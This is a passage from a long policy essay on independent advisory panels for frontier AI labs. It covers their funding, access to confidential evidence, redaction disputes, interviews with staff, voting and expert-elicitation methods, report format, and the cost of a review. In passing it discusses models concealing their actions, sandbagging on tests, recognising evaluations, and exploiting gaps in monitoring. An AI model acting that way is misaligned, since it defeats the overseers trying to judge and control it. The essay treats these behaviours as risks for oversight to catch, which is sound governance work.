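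**Pooled funding** would weaken each adviser's financial tie to any single company. Several labs could pay into a common fund, whose managers would pay every adviser the same fee regardless of their advice. Advisers would still depend on the industry as a whole, and the labs might all prefer advisers who rarely recommend delay. Public money would help reduce that dependence, and METR already receives some from Britain's AI Security Institute.

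**Appointment by a third party** addresses the risk that a lab will choose advisers who share its blind spots. Disclosure and recusal can't address that risk. A university or scientific academy could choose the first members, and the lab could reject a candidate only on security grounds, with written reasons. After that, the panel might choose its own replacements, as JASON does, but a group that recruits itself can easily become too uniform, so the outside institution should keep control of some seats. That institution would also need advice from people who understand frontier models, many of whom would have ties of their own. But they would only suggest names, so their bias would do less harm than bias on the panel.

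## What must a panel see, and who controls what it publishes?

Even independent advisers will give poor advice if the lab shows them only part of the evidence. To judge a dangerous model, they have to read some of the lab's secrets, and the lab has good reasons to keep many of these from the public. But what the panel may read is a separate question from what it may publish, because letting a few vetted people read a document under supervision is much less risky than publishing a report that anyone can download.

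### What a lab has to protect

The table lists a lab's main secrets, the harm a leak could do, and when a panel would need each one.

| Secret | What a leak could do | When a panel would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief could run the model without its safeguards, and the lab could not get it back | Almost never, since staff or evaluators can run tests for the panel |
| Training methods | Rivals, including careless ones, could build stronger models sooner | When the panel must judge what training rewarded |
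| Plans for computing power | Rivals could work out when the next model will arrive | When the lab says it has to hurry, or that it has set aside enough computing power for safety work |
| Customer data | Customers could lose their privacy or their own trade secrets | When an incident involves customers, and then usually without their names |
| Details of dangerous capabilities | Someone could use them to make a weapon or attack a network | When the danger is misuse, though one or two specialists could read them for the rest |
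| Weaknesses in safeguards and monitoring | Attackers could exploit them, and so could a misaligned model | In nearly every decision about internal use |
| Privileged legal advice | The lab's opponents in court could use it | Seldom, because lawyers can explain the legal limits without handing over their advice |

Weaknesses in a company's safeguards are probably the hardest secrets to handle, because the panel needs to know about them most often and they are dangerous until someone fixes them. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. A panel deciding whether OpenAI could safely use a new model internally would have wanted to know about these vulnerabilities immediately, long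 before it was safe to publish them.

A panel does not need to see a lab's legal advice. In American law, a company can usually keep its lawyers' advice out of court, but it may lose that protection if it shows the advice to outsiders. A lab could misuse this rule by copying a lawyer into every message about a worrying model and then calling the messages privileged. The panel's charter should therefore say that test results and incident reports go to the panel whether or not a lawyer has also received them.

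Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. Choosing panel members who advise more than one lab carries the same risk, even if they are less dependent on any one of them. A lab could reasonably withhold its training methods from those members while letting them read everything about a model's behaviour.

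### How much access does each decision need?

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that the access companies had given outside evaluators varied a great deal. They propose three access levels, which they think match the different standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | When it might suit |
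|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Ask it questions and read its answers, sometimes with its reasoning | The minimum, such as a list of safety measures and brief statements about internal tests | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see some of its internal workings and train it further on their own data | Substantial detail, such as how the company ran its tests and how well its filters work | A significant jump in capability |
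| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and change its internal workings in full | Nearly everything relevant, including full test reports and transcripts | A step change in capability, or a decision that depends on the evaluation |

These levels are for people who test models, but a panel would mostly read the testers' findings. It therefore needs the information that goes with AL3 but little or no direct access to the model. This is safer than AL3 itself, because the greatest security risks come from model access. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, an evaluator who can see a model's full internal workings might be able to reconstruct parts of it or even recover its weights. The information is still sensitive, because rivals could copy how a lab selects its training data and attackers could learn from the prompts that got past its filters.

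The information a panel needs depends on the decision. If a lab is deciding whether to continue a training run, the panel needs to know which behaviour earned rewards, how earlier versions of the model did on the same tests, and what happened in the worrying episodes. It usually doesn't need the training data. The panel needs the most information when a lab is deciding whether to use a powerful model internally for the first time. In the opening example of a lab with a week to decide, the panel should see the transcripts in which the model concealed what it had done, the full test reports, the permissions each copy would have, and the known gaps in monitoring.

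When advising on a release, the panel could often rely on the figures that go with AL2, such as how many dangerous requests the filters catch, because other outsiders have usually tested the model too. After an incident, it would need the logs and a list of the changes the lab had made since. Someone should also be able to question the model involved. The METR and Redwood Research staff who investigated the Hugging Face attack could not do this.

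A panel also needs to know how good the evidence is. The European code suggests giving outside evaluators at least 20 business days for most models, but those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they often find only the obvious problems. Asking a model questions also can't cover every situation it might encounter. The lab should therefore attach a short note to each result saying how long the testers had and what they could see, because a finding of no deception means much less after five days of questions than after a month with access to the model's internal workings.

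The lab's choice of documents can mislead a panel even when every document is accurate. If managers pick twenty transcripts from many thousands, the panel can't tell whether they are typical. The panel's analyst should draw the sample instead, and the lab should list any relevant material it has withheld and say why.

### The terms that labs offered in 2026

Outside evaluators worked under very different terms in 2026, even at the same company. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR could query the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and could read the model's raw reasoning. This is still black-box access by the definitions above. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR disclosed this in a note above its findings, but readers couldn't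 know whether the post would have been harsher without the review.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used a looser arrangement that covered several companies. Each one gave METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a full private report, and then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public facts it could disclose. The companies did not control METR's conclusions.

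Anthropic's programme gives METR more access than either of these. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that the six METR staff have company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does.

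Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can redact sensitive material before others read the text. For the two reviews METR published in November, METR says Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which covers nearly everything METR had gone inside the company to see. METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic could therefore remove the evidence for a conclusion it disliked, though it couldn't hide the conclusion itself.

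OpenAI's pilots are narrower, with an agreed subject for each organisation. OpenAI can evidently seek redactions, since Transluce may appeal against them to a committee of directors. These terms fall short of the access Altman promised, as critics say, but limited assignments expose fewer secrets and may be quicker to arrange. They would not suit a standing panel, because nobody knows in advance which documents will matter in an emergency.

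### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment is the best evidence so far of what happens when outsiders see a great deal but can publish much less. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. About nine of those eleven weeks came before Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access, so the assessment may be weak evidence of what that access will produce. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

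METR still saw a lot of Anthropic's internal information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR describing the access as "unprecedented". Anthropic supplied measurements from its training runs, figures on computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about fifteen employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The published argument relies mainly on a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5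 to 2.8.

The result depends on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would explain the gap. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the newest models, which makes further progress harder to measure.

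METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might.

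Readers can follow the argument from benchmark scores but not much of the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for judging whether a critical window is close, but readers have to trust METR on it because Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. They must also trust that Anthropic gave METR a fair selection of its data.

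Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious safety argument, because if certain methods have doubled one lab's pace, publishing them could speed up every other lab, including the least careful. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more for a given passage. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all, and he thinks Congress should ask to see the full version.

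Anthropic could also change what METR studied. The company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, but a lab that can withdraw a question after outsiders have started on it can avoid an awkward answer. A panel's charter should let managers withdraw a question only if they explain why to the directors and attach the panel's comments.

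The companion review shows why advisers should also read the private version of anything the lab publishes. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public sentence was defensible but sounded more certain than the company was, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed.

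### The dismissals at OpenAI

Documents are rarely enough. A panel also needs to talk to the people who ran the tests, because they often know which results they distrust. A dispute at OpenAI has made such conversations riskier for employees. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an internal investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) quotes the company calling this a "significant breach of trust".

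The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

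OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what the three had shared. Either account could be wholly or partly right. An employee who wants to help an investigator may still hand over something the company had good reason to withhold. A company may also enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who have embarrassed it.

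Whoever is right, the case could make other employees more guarded. The three researchers said they feared that how OpenAI had talked about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An engineer who has read about the dismissals may well give a panel short, cautious answers or ask a lawyer first. Either would be especially harmful when the panel has only two days.

A lab could reduce this fear by writing down what employees may tell the panel. The simplest rule would let any employee answer any of a panel member's questions about the decision under review, on the panel's own secure system, without asking a manager. The lab would still forbid employees to send model weights or customer records to the panel. If it believed an employee had broken the rule, it should tell the panel's chair and the board committee before punishing the employee, so that people outside management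 could judge whether the employee had only been helping the review.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest appointing a liaison to coordinate an outside evaluation. This would save the panel time, since an outsider rarely knows which of several hundred engineers ran a particular test. But a liaison who also chooses whom the panel meets could keep it away from staff who disagree with management. The panel should be free to contact people directly and interview them without the liaison in the room.

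### Reading rooms and company hardware

Outsiders can also leak secrets if they are hacked. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. A panel of professors reading a lab's secrets on their own laptops would probably be an easier target than METR.

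Other industries have ways to limit this risk, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues recommend several of them for AI. A company can keep sensitive documents in a reading room on its own premises, escort its visitors, give them accounts that expire, and record which files they open. A reading room is a good place for a panel's regular briefings and for the most dangerous documents. It would work badly in an emergency, when a member in London might have two days to give advice and need one of them to fly to San Francisco.

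For urgent work, the lab could give each member a company laptop that displays documents from its servers without storing them. A member could still photograph the screen, but the laptop would protect against hackers and carelessness, which are probably more likely to cause a leak. The lab would have to issue and test the laptops well before a crisis. It would also need a few secure rooms near where the members live for material too sensitive for a laptop, such as anything that requires a government clearance.

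A record of which files each member opened would help the lab trace a leak and help an innocent member clear their name. It would also show whether the panel had seen a document before giving its advice. But managers who could read the record during a review would learn which parts of their case the panel doubted. The security team should keep the record and let managers see it only with a director's consent.

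### Who should check the redactions?

If a lab can redact a panel's public report, someone who has read the full text should say whether the redactions were fair. METR has done this for Anthropic's own reports. In October 2025, it compared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models and found the redactions "justified on balance" by reasons the company had stated publicly (METR, 2025). It later judged the redactions in a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 by four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the reasons for them (METR, 2026).

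Such a statement can miss evidence that the lab left out of the draft. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that Anthropic's February report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, although the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic had been right to leave that evidence out. A panel should comment on both redactions and omissions, because a lab could otherwise avoid criticism of its redactions by leaving awkward material out of the draft.

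The reviewer may also hesitate to object to redactions. METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise them could affect its future access to companies. A standing panel would have the same worry, so a second reader with no stake in the result should settle disputes between the panel and the lab. This person would need permission to see the full report. A retired judge with a technical adviser might do it well. For each disputed passage, the lab would have to explain what harm publication would cause, and the reader would decide within a week or so whether to leave it out.

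A committee of directors could settle disputes over redactions instead of an outside reader, as in Transluce's agreement with OpenAI. The directors already have the right to see the material, so nobody else would learn the secrets. But they also owe a duty to the company and might treat embarrassment as harm, so an outsider would be better when the dispute is over criticism of management. A lab that didn't trust any outsider with the final decision could at least let the outside reader publish a sentence saying that they disagreed with the redaction.

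Redactions should also expire. Many of a lab's secrets lose their value within a year or two as rivals make the same discoveries, whereas instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous. The lab could set a date for each redacted passage by which it must either publish the passage or justify keeping it secret for longer. Otherwise, a passage could stay secret long after the reason for redacting it had gone, as the text of the 1949 hydrogen bomb report did for about 25 years.

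### Why the lab's copy can be complete

None of these restrictions need apply to the advice the panel gives the lab. A letter that quotes a transcript or describes a gap in monitoring gives the lab's directors only information the company already has. A public report also reaches competitors and attackers, and nobody can withdraw it. The panel should therefore write its full advice first, with all the evidence, and send it to the executives and the board committee at the same time. It can prepare a public version later, when the decision no longer depends on it.

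The panel should write the public version itself. Anthropic's August wording shows how a company can shorten an uncertain estimate into a reassuring one without saying anything false. A lab could likewise report that its advisers "supported" a plan when they had supported it only if it used half as many copies of the model. The lab could ask for redactions, but it should not be able to change the remaining text.

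Private advice can't do everything that public evidence does. Cotra argues that publishing evidence lets companies learn from one another's safety work, brings in scientists with different incentives, and lets others judge the evaluators. Her example is METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which left out the investigators' prompts and code but which she thinks a careful reader could interpret about as well as she could. The assessment of Anthropic did not meet that standard, and a panel's advice on an unreleased model would often be even further from meeting it. A lab that keeps a panel should still publish as much as it safely can about its models, because a few advisers can't replace all the other scientists who might find a mistake.

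Even the lab's own copy of the advice may need limits on what it includes and who can read it. An engineer who tells the panel that a manager ignored a warning may need the panel to keep their name from that manager. A member who also advises another lab must leave out that lab's secrets. If the advice describes how to catch a misaligned model, the lab should store it where its models cannot read it, which takes some care when the company's AI agents constantly search internal documents.

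## How should a panel reach and report its judgement?

After reading the evidence, a panel has to combine its members' opinions into one piece of advice. The simplest way is a majority vote. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority vote can be much more reliable than the individual voters. Suppose nine advisers must say whether a model is safe to use, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The majority will then be right about 90% of the time. As such a panel grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100%.

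The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls that last conclusion untenable. Real experts share evidence, training and methods, so they tend to be wrong on the same questions. A secret ballot stops them from copying one another's votes, but it doesn't remove the errors they already share.

### What shared errors do to a panel

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) proved that a majority's accuracy cannot exceed the chance that the shared evidence points to the truth. Suppose that chance is 80%, and each adviser has a 70% chance of reading the evidence correctly. One adviser alone is right 62% of the time and a majority of nine 74% of the time, but even a panel of thousands could not exceed 80%. This limit is a serious problem in AI because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave well, in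 which case all nine advisers would read the same reassuring transcripts.

A majority vote can be less accurate than one adviser's judgement. If a case is so misleading that each adviser has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote of nine advisers is right about 27% of the time. Nobody can tell beforehand which cases are like this, but cases involving a new kind of model are plausible candidates.

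Shared errors also affect panels that average their members' estimates instead of voting. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, all n experts are equally accurate and each pair's errors have the same correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of a single estimate, so the group is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. For example, nine experts with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent experts.

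| Correlation between errors | 3 experts are worth | 9 experts are worth | 100 experts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The formula applies to averages, so it can't be used to calculate how often a majority vote will be right. Nobody has measured r for experts on AI risk, but it is probably high because many of them have worked at the same few labs and read the same papers. The table still shows a lab that varied backgrounds matter more than panel size, since three experts with a correlation of 0.2 are worth slightly more than a hundred with a correlation of 0.5.

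Panel members are also less likely to all be misled by the same document if they gather evidence separately. Two members could each draw their own sample of transcripts, while a third interviews the engineers before reading the lab's summary. They would pool their findings later.

### Voting order at the FDA

Members can also adopt one another's errors during the meeting. Until 2007 the FDA's advisers usually voted aloud, one after another, each giving reasons with the vote. In August of that year the agency recommended that they all vote at the same time and explain their votes afterwards, because it was worried about herding, in which people set aside their own information and copy earlier voters.

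Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimated that about half of the advisers they studied were willing to vote against their private assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. They estimated that advisers actually did this in about 9% of the votes cast in sequence. Both figures come from a statistical model, since nobody can observe what an adviser privately thought.

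*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 FDA committee meetings from 1999 to 2016, found that the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26% after the change to simultaneous voting. Adjusted for the kind of product and the committee's membership, the fall was smaller, to about 32%. Slightly more than half of this effect came through the discussions, which covered more varied subjects than before. Members also asked one another more questions, and the quieter ones spoke more. The study's explanation is that advisers who can't see their colleagues' votes before casting their own have to find out during the discussion what those colleagues know.

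The advice may have improved too. Among drugs that a committee had supported and the FDA had approved, 8.6% from before the change later left the market because of safety or effectiveness problems, compared with 3.4% from after it. Among drugs that entered the market without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, 32.6% from before the change later received one, compared with 8.8% from after it. The committees had not simply become stricter, since they supported 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it.

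This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Every committee changed at once, so there was no comparison group, and the FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in those years. Only 11 drugs were withdrawn, and newer drugs had had less time for problems to emerge. When the researchers adjusted for time on the market, the fall in new boxed warnings remained statistically significant, but the fall in withdrawals did not.

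Speaking order may matter as well. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined meetings of a heart-device panel from 1997 to 2005 and found that members who spoke later were more often in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. If members simply followed earlier speakers, those who spoke later would have been in the minority less often. But the study left out unanimous votes, where such herding could have been strongest.

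A lab's panel should vote simultaneously, since this takes no extra effort, even though the evidence that it improves decisions is only suggestive. Members should also write down their first opinions before anyone speaks, so that the speaking order matters less.

### How structured expert judgement works

A yes-or-no vote doesn't record how confident each adviser is. An adviser who thinks a model is 51% likely to be safe casts the same vote as one who is 99% sure. In structured expert judgement, experts give probabilities instead, and the organisers test how good each expert is at giving them.

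Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, explains the version known as the Classical Model, which researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands developed. Another protocol, called IDEA, adds a discussion and a second round of estimates, and Hemming and colleagues have shown how to combine it with the Delft weights. The combined procedure has five steps:

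1. Each expert answers the panel's questions privately. For an unknown quantity, they give a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

2. The experts answer test questions in the same way. A facilitator knows the true answers or will learn them soon. With 20 questions, about two true answers should fall outside an expert's ranges. Three or four could be bad luck, but ten would show that the ranges were too narrow or in the wrong place.

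3. The facilitator gives each expert two scores. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, miss by at least as much. The information score rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody can do well by giving uselessly wide ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and an expert whose calibration falls below a chosen cut-off gets no weight.

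4. The experts compare their estimates and discuss why they differ. They don't have to agree.

5. Each expert privately revises their estimates, and the facilitator combines them using the weights.

Calibration affects the experts' weights much more than information does. Aspinall says that in a typical exercise with ten experts and twenty test questions, calibration scores can differ by a factor of more than 10,000, while information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of three.

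Reputation is a poor substitute for the test questions, even if eminent people may find them insulting. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions. The experts largely agreed about who would do best, but their rankings predicted performance poorly.

### The volcano advisers on Montserrat

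Aspinall and a colleague first suggested using the method for volcanoes because of a false alarm. In 1976 the authorities on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe evacuated a large population for several months, but the feared eruption never developed. The scientists quarrelled in public and lost much of their credibility.

In July 1995 the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat became active after about 400 years of quiet. Within weeks, the scientists there drew up a short set of test questions, including one that asked what percentage of deaths worldwide had been due to pyroclastic flows, which are fast avalanches of hot gas and ash. Over the next decade more than 70 scientists and support staff took part. Local technicians could give their views alongside visiting professors, and Aspinall thinks a traditional hierarchy would have ignored the technicians.

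At the method's most discriminating setting, the best-scoring scientist received 48,000 times the weight of the worst. Another setting reduced the ratio to 27. The second setting seems wiser, because a few hastily written questions can't justify counting one scientist's opinion 48,000 times as much as another's.

In June 1997 a pyroclastic flow killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone. A risk panel made the first comprehensive assessment that December, and a standing scientific committee appointed by the British government took over in 2003. It usually met every six months to study the latest data from the island's observatory and estimate the probabilities of perhaps 10 to 30 events, such as a large explosion, over the following year. Computer simulations used these probabilities to calculate each resident's chance of being killed, which officials could compare with the risks of ordinary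 jobs and hazards.

Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, compared 110 of the probabilities with what happened. They used a measure based on the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't occur and 0.81 if it does. Of the 75 forecasts that mattered most for people's lives, 83% beat an uninformed baseline. The volcano killed nobody else in the years up to their report.

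These are good results, though the two scientists were assessing work in which they had taken part, and an uninformed baseline is a low standard. About one in six of the life-critical forecasts failed to meet it. It is also hard to say how many lives the committee saved, because officials never formally told it why they moved the boundaries of the danger zones, and few if any of those decisions can be traced to specific advice. The observatory, which gave the daily warnings, deserves some of the credit.

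A lab could copy much of this before a critical window opens. It could write test questions from its own records, such as how often an earlier model fabricated a step in a thousand coding sessions, or how many harmful requests got past a filter. The panel could answer twenty of them in a quiet month. According to Aspinall, such an exercise takes an expert from a few hours to a week, so a panel already scored on the test questions could probably make and revise a handful of estimates within two days.

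The weights would deserve less trust than they did on Montserrat, where the scientists watched one volcano for years. Someone who predicts an old model's error rate well may still misjudge a new model that deceives people in an unfamiliar way. Aspinall acknowledges that calibration is already harder to justify for volcanoes than for weather. A lab's facilitator should therefore limit the differences between members' weights and report the plain average alongside the weighted one. If the two averages differ a lot, the directors should know that the answer depends on which members they trust more.

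### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

Good methods for combining opinions are of little use if the panel has misread the evidence. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, can make the evidence easier to check. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its surroundings. It then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need.

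Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined this argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them.

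The reviewers used a method called Assurance 2.0, which comes from engineering fields where failures can kill people. Each reviewer first read the case alone and listed doubts. They then checked the logic of every step, worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm, and judged how strongly the tests supported each claim. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the original case fails.

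The reviewers found basic gaps in the safety case. The company had not defined "severe harm", so they had to choose their own thresholds, such as losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on deployment or it was only research.

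The reviewers also challenged the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. They cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, though nobody had hidden anything. They also cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a bad software release. The CrowdStrike example is persuasive, but Knight's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold.

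Their judgement of the tests is the most useful part for a panel. They judged that the results gave "moderate confirmation" that the model lacked the relevant abilities on the company's own tasks, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked them in real use. A panel that received only the test scores could easily take them to show that the model lacked these abilities in real use too. The company also had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

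The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. This is a good way to counter a developer's optimism, but people who look for faults will nearly always find some. Barrett and colleagues don't claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They praise the company for publishing an unusually clear argument and say the gaps reflect the state of the field.

Four person-months is far too long for an urgent decision. But the six reviewers' combined notes from the first reading already contained many of the main concerns. The reviewers also spent much of their effort reconstructing information the company might have been able to supply, and they say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. A lab's panel could therefore do a useful first review in a day or two. The lab should write most of the safety case while the model is still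 in training, so that the panel can settle definitions early and concentrate on the new evidence during an emergency.

### What the panel's report should contain

The scientists at L'Aquila met without an agreed question, so a lab's panel should begin its report by stating exactly what the lab asked. The table shows an invented report on the opening example, in which a lab wants thousands of copies of a possibly misaligned model to work on the model's successor.

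| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | May the lab run 5,000 copies on research code from Monday, with the permissions listed in the appendix? |
| Evidence seen | Full test reports, 200 transcripts that the panel's analyst chose at random, and interviews with six engineers |
| Evidence withheld or missing | The lab withheld its training data, and no test lasted longer than eight hours |
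| Probability | A 13% chance that a copy deliberately evades monitoring within 30 days; members' estimates run from 2% to 40% |
| Advice | Start with 200 copies that cannot edit the monitoring code; seven members in favour, two against |
| Dissent | Two members would run no copies until someone explains the concealment in the transcripts |
| What would change the advice | Stop if another copy conceals its actions; consider expanding if week-long tests find no concealment |
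| Expiry | After 14 days, or earlier if the lab changes the model or has a serious incident |

The panel should give the probability of a defined event by a set deadline, because a phrase like "some risk of deception" could mean 2% to one director and 40% to another. It should also report the range of its members' estimates. Suppose nine members estimate 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 15, 30 and 40%. The average is about 13%, but reporting only that would hide the fact that two members are much more worried than the rest. Each member should also give a range for their own estimate, so that the directors can see whether an adviser who says 10% is fairly confident or mostly guessing.

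The panel should keep its estimates separate from its advice. Two members may agree that the risk is 13% and still disagree about whether to accept it, and the lab can see this only if the report gives both the estimates and the advice.

Dissenters should write their own paragraphs in the panel's report. Members may feel pressure to agree, because unanimous advice carries more weight. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* reports that the FDA followed about 97% of its committees' unanimous recommendations, compared with 82% of their majority ones. But Aspinall argues, in an article summarised in Resources' *The Cooke Method* (2010), that forcing experts to agree can be counterproductive and that it is better to measure their uncertainty. The lab may also learn from the dissent what to monitor if it goes ahead.

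The expiry date follows the practice on Montserrat, where each assessment was valid only until the next significant event. Barrett and colleagues found a similar need in AI, because companies keep trying to give their models abilities, such as better planning, that could undermine an earlier safety case. The panel should therefore reconsider the question whenever there is a new version of the model.

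The report should fit on two or three pages, with the evidence in an appendix. The Montserrat committee published a summary of four or five pages alongside a much longer technical report, but it had a few weeks. When a forecast's deadline passes, the panel should record whether the event happened. After a few years the lab would have a small set of real results for checking its advisers' calibration, and would depend less on test questions about old models.

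## When is a panel's advice worth the delay, and should it bind the lab?

Even a clear, careful report from a panel wastes time if management ignores it. Consulting the panel also delays the decision and lets more people see the lab's secrets. A short formula makes it easier to weigh these drawbacks against the benefit, although nobody knows the true values of most of its terms.

### A simple calculation

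Suppose the lab's staff have finished their own checks and management intends to go ahead. Compared with going ahead at once, the value V of consulting the panel first is:

V = h[p·s·L − (1 − p)·f·D] − d − q·K

The table explains each term and gives it an invented value. The units could be millions of dollars.

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| h | Chance that the lab heeds the panel | Varies |
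| p | Chance that the action is dangerous | 0.05 |
| s | Chance that the panel detects the danger, if there is one | 0.6 |
| L | Net loss avoided when the lab heeds a correct warning | 1,000 |
| f | Chance of a false alarm, if the action is safe | 0.2 |
| D | Cost of heeding a false alarm | 20 |
| d | Cost of the review, including the delay | 5 |
| q | Added chance of a leak | 0.01 |
| K | Cost of a leak | 200 |

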